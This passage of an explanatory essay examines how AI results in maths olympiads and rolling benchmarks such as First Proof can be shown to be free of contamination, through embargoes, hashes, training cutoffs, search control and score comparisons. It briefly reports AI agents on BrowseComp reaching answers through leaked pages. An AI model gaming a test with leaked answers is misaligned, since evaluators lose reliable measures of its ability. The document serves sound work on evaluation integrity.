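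The regulations bar the leaders from contacting contestants until the second exam ends and let the jury disqualify a team that breaks the rules, but they don't mention AI companies. More than a hundred countries take part, so well over a hundred people hold the problems for several days. OpenAI has said that it employs many former contestants, who may have friends among those people. There is no evidence that anyone passed a problem to a company, but a time limit would not prevent such a leak, because L would fall before the clock started.

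The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) handled the starting time better. On 4 September 2025, in Baku, university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems. OpenAI entered an AI track that ran at the same time as the main contest, and the organisers' system judged its programs the same way as the teams'. Google's model worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the teams. OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, Google's solved ten, and the best human team solved eleven.

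The teams were still working, so there were no public solutions to find. The organisers also received OpenAI's answers as it produced them, so C did not depend on the company's word. Automatic judging also records failed attempts, and OpenAI needed nine submissions for the hardest problem. But the models ran on the companies' own hardware, so the organisers could not see how much of it was used.

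### Elapsed time and computing

A company could meet a limit of four and a half hours and still use 4,500 machine-hours, about six months on one machine, by running a thousand copies of a model at once. If each copy writes 100 tokens (fragments of words) per second, together they would write about 1.6 billion, which would cost about $16,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million.

The mathematician Terence Tao, an Olympiad gold medallist, made this point in July 2025 by imagining a team leader who puts the students in a time machine, so that they have months or years to work while four and a half hours pass in the exam room. He also imagined a leader who lets all six students work together and submits only their best solution to each problem, or who quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. He said he would not comment on companies' own results unless they had disclosed their methods before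 the competition.

Google said its model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and OpenAI said its model thought for hours, but neither company disclosed how much computing power its model used in total. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the amount, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

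This makes the improvement from 2024 to 2025 hard to measure in hours. A three-day run on one machine takes 72 machine-hours, and sixteen machines could finish the same work in four and a half hours if it divided evenly among them. A shorter run can therefore result from more hardware, better reasoning, or both. The later models had clearly improved in other ways, since they solved one more problem and didn't need anyone to translate the questions into Lean.

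A model's score also depends on how people use it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the public models that scored below 40% in the *MathArena* tests. Within days, outside researchers got it to solve the first five problems by using a longer procedure and some hints, such as to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Even a single number can be a large hint. One commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* would have called it cheating if the prompt for Problem 4 had contained the number 6.

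Running extra copies of a system doesn't cause contamination, as long as none of them can access a solution. But it makes comparing the system with a student or a rival's system on time alone misleading. Organisers who want such comparisons have to cap tokens or spending separately and ask for the prompts. First Proof set a 24-hour limit but didn't limit spending, whereas *FrontierMath Erdős* capped spending for each problem.

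### Two kinds of embargo

Embargoes can cover solutions or results. An embargo on solutions protects the test itself by delaying L. The Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO) needs one because countries sit the exam at different times. *Procedures and Regulations for the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, 2026* (2026) scheduled the exam for the afternoon of 9 March in the Americas and Oceania, and the morning of 10 March in Asia and the western Pacific. Supervisors had to collect the question papers at the end, and each paper carried a warning not to discuss the problems online until the organisers had posted them. The Ramanujan Challenge similarly asked people not to post complete solutions before its deadline.

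The IMO has a much longer embargo on the shortlisted problems it doesn't use. Everyone must keep them secret until the end of the following year's contest, and in the meantime more than a hundred delegations hold copies. An evaluator who used these problems as fresh ones would have to trust every delegation not to leak them.

An embargo on results is meant to keep public attention on the students for a few days and give graders time to work. It doesn't affect L unless a company publishes its proofs along with its score. OpenAI did so in 2025, which made its proofs available to any company that hadn't finished its own run.

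### The announcements of July 2025

OpenAI's result came from a three-person team that had decided to attempt the Olympiad only a few months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. Team member Alexander Wei announced the score on X at about 6 p.m. Queensland time on 19 July 2025, just after the award ceremony ended.

The next day another AI company, Harmonic, wrote that the IMO Board had asked it and the other leading AI companies that took part "to hold on releasing our results until Jul 28th". *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* quotes the post and says OpenAI apparently violated an embargo agreement. It also reports that Google DeepMind had prepared its announcement for the agreed date and then moved it to an earlier date. Google published on 21 July.

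OpenAI gave a different account of what it had been told. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said the IMO had e-mailed the company about two months earlier to propose a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version. Before announcing, the company spoke to one board member, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony. Brown said no one asked it to wait longer.

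Both accounts can be true. Harmonic was describing a request to companies that took part, and OpenAI had not officially entered. The participating companies reportedly settled the date with Olympiad officials at a meeting on 16 July, which OpenAI did not attend. So OpenAI seems not to have broken a promise, though it could have asked the organisers what other companies had agreed to.

Demis Hassabis, Google's chief of AI research, said his company had respected the board's original request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said the company had since received permission to publish, and that its result was "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators".

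People who had worked on the contest objected to that kind of language. One coordinator's account, *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, describes representatives of AI companies walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Two coordinators and the team's leader have to agree on each student's mark, using a confidential marking scheme. They refer disagreements to a senior coordinator and, if necessary, to the jury. According to the coordinator, the companies took part without any formal agreement or regulations. Students' marks are published even when they score zero, whereas a company could stay silent. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and complains that the press was writing about AI instead of the students.

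The coordinator does not name the companies with the laptops, so the criticism may not apply to Google. Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google's 35 points and said that the graders had found the proofs clear and precise. He also said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including whether people had helped or whether anyone could reproduce the results. The graders could check whether a proof was correct but not how the company had obtained it.

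### A hash first, the score later

OpenAI could have dated its proofs and still waited until 28 July. It could have posted a salted hash of them as soon as the second session ended, then published the proofs and salt on the agreed date. The hash would not have revealed the score or taken attention from the students. If even the existence of an entry had to stay secret, a private timestamp from an outside authority would have worked equally well.

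An early hash would also have been better evidence against contamination than the announcement. If it had appeared at 20:00 UTC on 16 July, for example, readers would have known that the proofs existed within about 16 hours of Myers posting the problem statements. Organisers could also require a hash within five hours of releasing the problems, which would give an unsupervised run a fixed start and end.

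Companies may still prefer to announce their results rather than publish a hash. A hash secures priority over a solution, but that matters little at an Olympiad, where the jury has solutions before the exam and many students find their own during it. OpenAI and Google were competing to be known as the first company with a gold-level score, and newspapers don't report hashes. Opening a hash on 28 July would have proved that OpenAI had its proofs by 16 July, but another company might have had a week of news coverage by then. And if a grader had found a gap in the proofs in the meantime, leaving the hash unopened would have looked like an admission of failure.

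Companies find it easier to hold back their results when their competitors do the same. Once OpenAI had announced, Google had less to gain from waiting another week. Organisers can remove much of the pressure to announce early by publishing all the scores at the same time, but only for companies that agree to enter.

### The 2026 Olympiad

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, with exams on 15 and 16 July and the closing ceremony on 20 July. Two days later, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system Celia on the same day. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks, including three from the Chinese team (机器之心, *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制*, 2026).

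AFP describes more definite conditions than in 2025. The companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and the companies had a set time to submit their answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the Olympiad's organisers graded its proofs. These conditions address part of the coordinator's complaint, because the companies no longer chose all of them.

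Withholding the problems from AI companies until after the exam protects the contestants, since nobody at a company can send them an answer. It protects the AI test less well, because contestants may start posting solutions while the systems are working. The ICPC's simultaneous start avoids this but requires organisers to trust the companies with live problems. Organisers unwilling to take that risk have to cut off the systems' internet access, and someone other than the companies has to check that it is off.

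The 2026 regulations still contain no conditions for AI systems and no date before which companies must stay silent. Xiaohongshu and Huawei made their announcements two days after the closing ceremony, whereas the board's 2025 request, as Harmonic reported it, would have meant waiting nine days. A news page from IMO (2026) covers the ceremony and OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT Pro subscriptions to gold medallists, but lists no AI scores.

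The 2026 scores are not directly comparable with those of 2025 either. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's result came from a branch of its model running in an internal harness that generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. OpenAI's model worked without tools in 2025. The model that Xiaohongshu released on 14 August is not the system that was tested, so outsiders can't use it to repeat the run.

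By then a perfect score no longer distinguished one company from another. AFP reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four scored a perfect 42. His test was unofficial, and no organisers controlled access to search or marked the proofs. Moonshot's entry was Kimi K3, the model behind the system that solved none of First Proof's ten research problems in October.

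The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has gone further in defining what its results mean. In June 2026 it published rules for a track open to AI models (IOAI, 2026). The jury publishes the ranking and marks the entries whose output process it has verified. Companies can disclose details for this verification in confidence. Only the organisers may compare the models with human contestants. A company may enter a model that the public cannot use, but such an entry receives only a percentile for reference and cannot win an award.

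## Can a result still count after the answers are public?

After an Olympiad or a First Proof round ends, the problems and answers stay online, and other teams use them to test new systems. L has already passed for these teams, so a hash of their own answers doesn't help. They have to show that the model was finished before the published answers appeared and that neither the system nor its operators used them.

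Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RMA*, try to show that their result on First Proof's first round still counts even though the answers were public. RMA is a system that repeatedly looks for gaps in a draft proof and repairs them. Using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it solved eight of the ten problems, as many as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved between them. A solution counted as correct only if at least three mathematicians, who didn't know which system had written it, agreed. Opus 4.6 on its own solved none. That is mild evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers, but it doesn't rule out that RMA found them online.

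### The training cutoff

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the First Proof problems and solutions cannot have been in Opus 4.6's training data, because both came out in February 2026, after the model's August 2025 training cutoff.

The August date comes from *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, an Anthropic help page. The model's system card, a document about its training and testing, gives May 2025 for information from the public internet. It gives no dates for the other training data, which includes data from contractors, chats that users agreed to share, and data that Anthropic generated. The model then went through a further stage of training. Both dates are at least five months before First Proof, so the difference doesn't matter here, but neither clearly covers everything the model learned from.

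The model's release date is better evidence. A note in the system card shows that Opus 4.6 was already public by 10 February 2026, and the official First Proof solutions became public late on 13 February, so the released model can't have learned from them. Readers can check this without trusting Anthropic's account of its training data, but they still have to assume that no solution reached the company privately. The First Proof mathematicians had tried their questions on models from Google and OpenAI, so those trials are less of a worry for an Anthropic model.

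The release date helps only if Zhao and colleagues used the same version that Anthropic released in February. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. OpenAI says in a document on its GPT-5.6 models that its comparison figures for earlier models come from "the latest versions of those models". A team that tests late should therefore record the exact version and the date of each run.

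European law now requires developers to publish a summary of each model's training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a model further must update this summary every six months, or sooner if the new data requires a significant change to it. A small update that added ten proofs could therefore go unreported for months.

These summaries also show that a single cutoff can mislead. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the end of the company's web crawl to about May 2026, but some of the training data is from as late as 6 August, and the model reached the European market on 3 September. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes datasets with various cutoffs, some in July 2026, the month of release. Assuming a cutoff several months before release, as was the case for Opus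 4.6, would be wrong for both models.

Other summaries are vaguer or hard to find. AIAL found that the summary for GPT-5.5, the model behind three of the four systems in First Proof's second round, gives no exact date for the latest data and no indication of whether training continued afterwards. AIAL came across some developers' summaries only by accident, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

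A developer can also be wrong about its own training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that the model hadn't trained on, so the mistake didn't inflate them. But since a company can make this mistake about a well-known benchmark, outsiders should be cautious about a cutoff that nobody else has checked.

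Even an accurate cutoff doesn't protect against older sources, such as the earlier proof that nearly matched the one for First Proof's question 9. It also doesn't cover the harness. A team that writes its prompts and procedures after the answers are out can fit them to the known solutions, perhaps without meaning to. Zhao and colleagues state that they didn't tune RMA on a separate set of 30 problems they used to compare its versions. Their list of precautions for First Proof doesn't include a similar statement.

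### Control of search

RMA can search the literature, and by the time it attempted the First Proof problems, a short search could have found the official solutions. Zhao and colleagues built two safeguards into the code. Each call to the model starts with no memory of earlier conversations, and the system can't open the folders that hold its own past solutions.

A human reviewer checked every web address the system requested and rejected any page that contained, summarised or pointed to a solution, including forum posts and copies on other sites. This is more precise than blocking whole websites, since a site full of useful papers may also have one page that discusses the problem. The team recorded the addresses so that others could audit them.

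The reviewer has to recognise a solution even when it uses different notation or is part of a more general theorem. The reviewer, who decides what the system may read, must therefore know the official solution well. Extracts in search results can also leak a solution, because two lines can give away the main idea before anyone has judged the page. Zhao and colleagues report that no page revealing a solution got through, but the reviewers who made that judgement worked for the team whose result depended on it.

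Anthropic's experience with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, suggests that a first screening will miss some leaks. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that an improved check found nine answers reached by unintended means that the original check had missed, and that it marked them wrong. In a run with several agents working together, the new check flagged eleven such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and five of the eleven answers were still correct. A system that finds a leaked answer may not have needed it, so running the question again without the leak is fairer than accepting or discarding the original answer.

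Turning off web access altogether is simpler. Jiang and colleagues ran their system, Ansatz, on First Proof's second and third batches after the answers were public, but blocked every part of the system from searching the web or retrieving pages. They checked the records of the third-batch run afterward and found no web searches.

An offline run can still have access to files. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the permissions they gave each part of the system don't isolate it from the rest of the computer. They kept the official answers for separate grading sessions and barred the solving sessions from using them, but readers have to trust that the solving sessions couldn't access a copy. Ansatz also has a tool for searching published theorems, and an outside audit should cover that tool as well as the web.

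The evidence that the model hadn't trained on the answers is much stronger for the third batch than for the second. For the third, Ansatz ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released six weeks before the answers appeared on 14 October. For the second, it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol from 13 to 17 September, three months after the answers came out. Jiang and colleagues give no training cutoff for Sol in their account of the protocol, and in August OpenAI issued a document on updates to GPT-5.6. The dates therefore don't rule out that Sol had trained on the answers, and turning off web access during the run wouldn't have changed that.

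Ansatz's most surprising second-batch result was a proof for Problem 4, on which none of the four official entrants had made substantial progress. Some details suggest that the answer was not memorised. The first attempt failed after about six hours, and Ansatz accumulated 586 intermediate results before it succeeded. Four simplified versions of the system, all using Sol, also failed. If Sol had known the official proof well, at least one of them would probably have produced it. However, the successful run was a continuation in which an operator had made the system seek advice on its overall approach. The advice came from a model without tools, but the answer was already public when the operator chose the moment to intervene. No expert has graded the proof, so it may also be wrong.

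### Scores on old and new questions

Another approach is to compare scores on old and new questions, as critics did with GPT-4 and Codeforces in 2023.

In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics questions designed to match the public set GSM8K. Cruz and Aji cite falls in accuracy of up to 13% among Phi and Mistral models, a figure from the first version of the GSM1k paper. The later version puts the largest fall at 8% and finds little sign of a problem in the leading models of the time. It also reports that accuracy tended to fall further in models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions. This points to some memorisation, as does the link between GPT-4's scores and copies of Codeforces problems on GitHub.

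A gap in scores is weaker evidence on its own. Talwar reports that when researchers collected new images for well-known image recognition tests, models did noticeably worse on them, although the models' ranking hardly changed. Researchers have mostly attributed the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to years of reusing the same test. New questions can be slightly harder even when the people writing them follow the original procedure closely.

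Testing a model released before either set of questions existed is one way to separate the two explanations. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old questions and 82% on the new ones, while the earlier model scores 70% and 64%. The earlier model can't have seen either set, so its six-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the new questions are. Contamination might then explain about two points of the recent model's eight-point drop. This estimate is rough because the extra difficulty may not affect a weak model and a strong one equally.

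Rolling benchmarks, which now include First Proof in mathematics, make such comparisons possible by adding questions regularly. OpenAI's and ProofCouncil's official scores both rose between June and October. Scores would be expected to fall if the systems had relied on memorising old problems, but the models had also improved. Ansatz solved nine problems in full in each of the two batches, as judged by its own model. That model had also changed, so a stronger GPT-6 Astra could have hidden the loss of any advantage Sol had. To detect contamination, a team would have to run the same frozen system on both batches.

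Ten problems are also too few to separate small differences from luck. If a system solved nine old problems and seven new ones, the difference would be only about 1.2 standard errors. Changes in grading can matter as much. When Zhao and colleagues had their own panel regrade the second-round entries, ProofCouncil's score rose from six problems to seven, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and UCLA's harness each fell from five to three. RMA passed eight with the same panel, but nobody knows how it would have done with the official referees.

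A private test can support a late result more directly. The organisers of SOOHAK Challenge Hard, a set of 40 unpublished mathematics problems, ran RMA three times and graded its answers themselves. RMA solved 42.5% of the problems on average, while Claude Opus 4.8, the model it uses, solved 12.5% on its own. RMA's methods seem to help even when there is no public answer to find, which makes its First Proof results more believable. The test doesn't show that any particular First Proof solution was free of contamination.

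Comparing two systems built on the same model has a further advantage, because both start with whatever that model has memorised. Zhao and colleagues tested RMA on 300 mathematical statements that people had already proved, with the web turned off. RMA produced computer-checked proofs of 213, and Opus 4.8 alone produced 121. They concede that the model may have seen some of the proofs in training. The score of 213 is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of discovery, but memorisation can't easily explain the whole difference of 92 unless RMA is better at retrieving proofs the model has memorised.

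### Forecasts

Questions about the future avoid most of these problems. If a system files a forecast on Monday for a match on Friday, there is no result to leak on Monday. L can't be earlier than the match, whose date is known. A trustworthy date on the forecast is then nearly enough to rule out contamination.

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses this design. Every two weeks the organisers publish questions, some taken from prediction markets and others about economic figures or similar data, and entrants have a day to submit probabilities. The organisers hold the forecasts until the outcomes are known, then grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't,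 while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Some outcomes are settled before they become public. A statistics office knows the inflation rate before announcing it, so L for that question is earlier than the announcement. A good forecast also may not be the system's own work, because the system could have copied the current odds from a prediction market. These exceptions are narrow, and organisers can avoid many of them by choosing suitable questions.

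The main drawback is the wait. To get results sooner, developers often test models on events that have already happened, using a model with an earlier training cutoff and limiting its searches to pages from before the event. The forecast then comes after L, so the doubts about cutoffs and search apply again. In a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evaluating AI forecasters, Daniel Paleka and colleagues documented several leaks in such tests. A search engine's date filter may return a page that someone has since updated with the outcome. The order of the results can also reflect what later turned out to be important.

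The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone builds a test in December 2026 from questions whose outcomes are already known, and one of them is whether a certain event will happen before 2030. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be known until 2030. A model that used this pattern would answer all such questions correctly without any information about the events.

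### How much assurance each gives

Live forecasts give the most assurance, but they only work for questions about the future. For problems that already have answers, the next best evidence is a training cutoff before the answers were published, provided the model was also released before then. Controlling the model's access to search is slightly weaker evidence because outsiders usually have to rely on the team's own records. Comparing old and new scores is the weakest because it can raise or reduce suspicion about a model but can't show that a particular answer is uncontaminated.

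| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Live forecast | The dates of the forecast and the event | Nobody involved knew the outcome early |
| Training cutoff, backed by a release date | The model was public before the answers | The model didn't change, and no solution reached the developer privately |
| Control of search | Any logs the team publishes | The logs are complete, and no answers were on the computer |
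| Old and new scores | Both sets of scores | The two sets were equally hard |

A result on a mathematics problem can count after the answers are public only if the model was released before the answers and its search was controlled. Ansatz's third-batch run meets both conditions, apart from the question of files on the computer, but it lacks a human referee.
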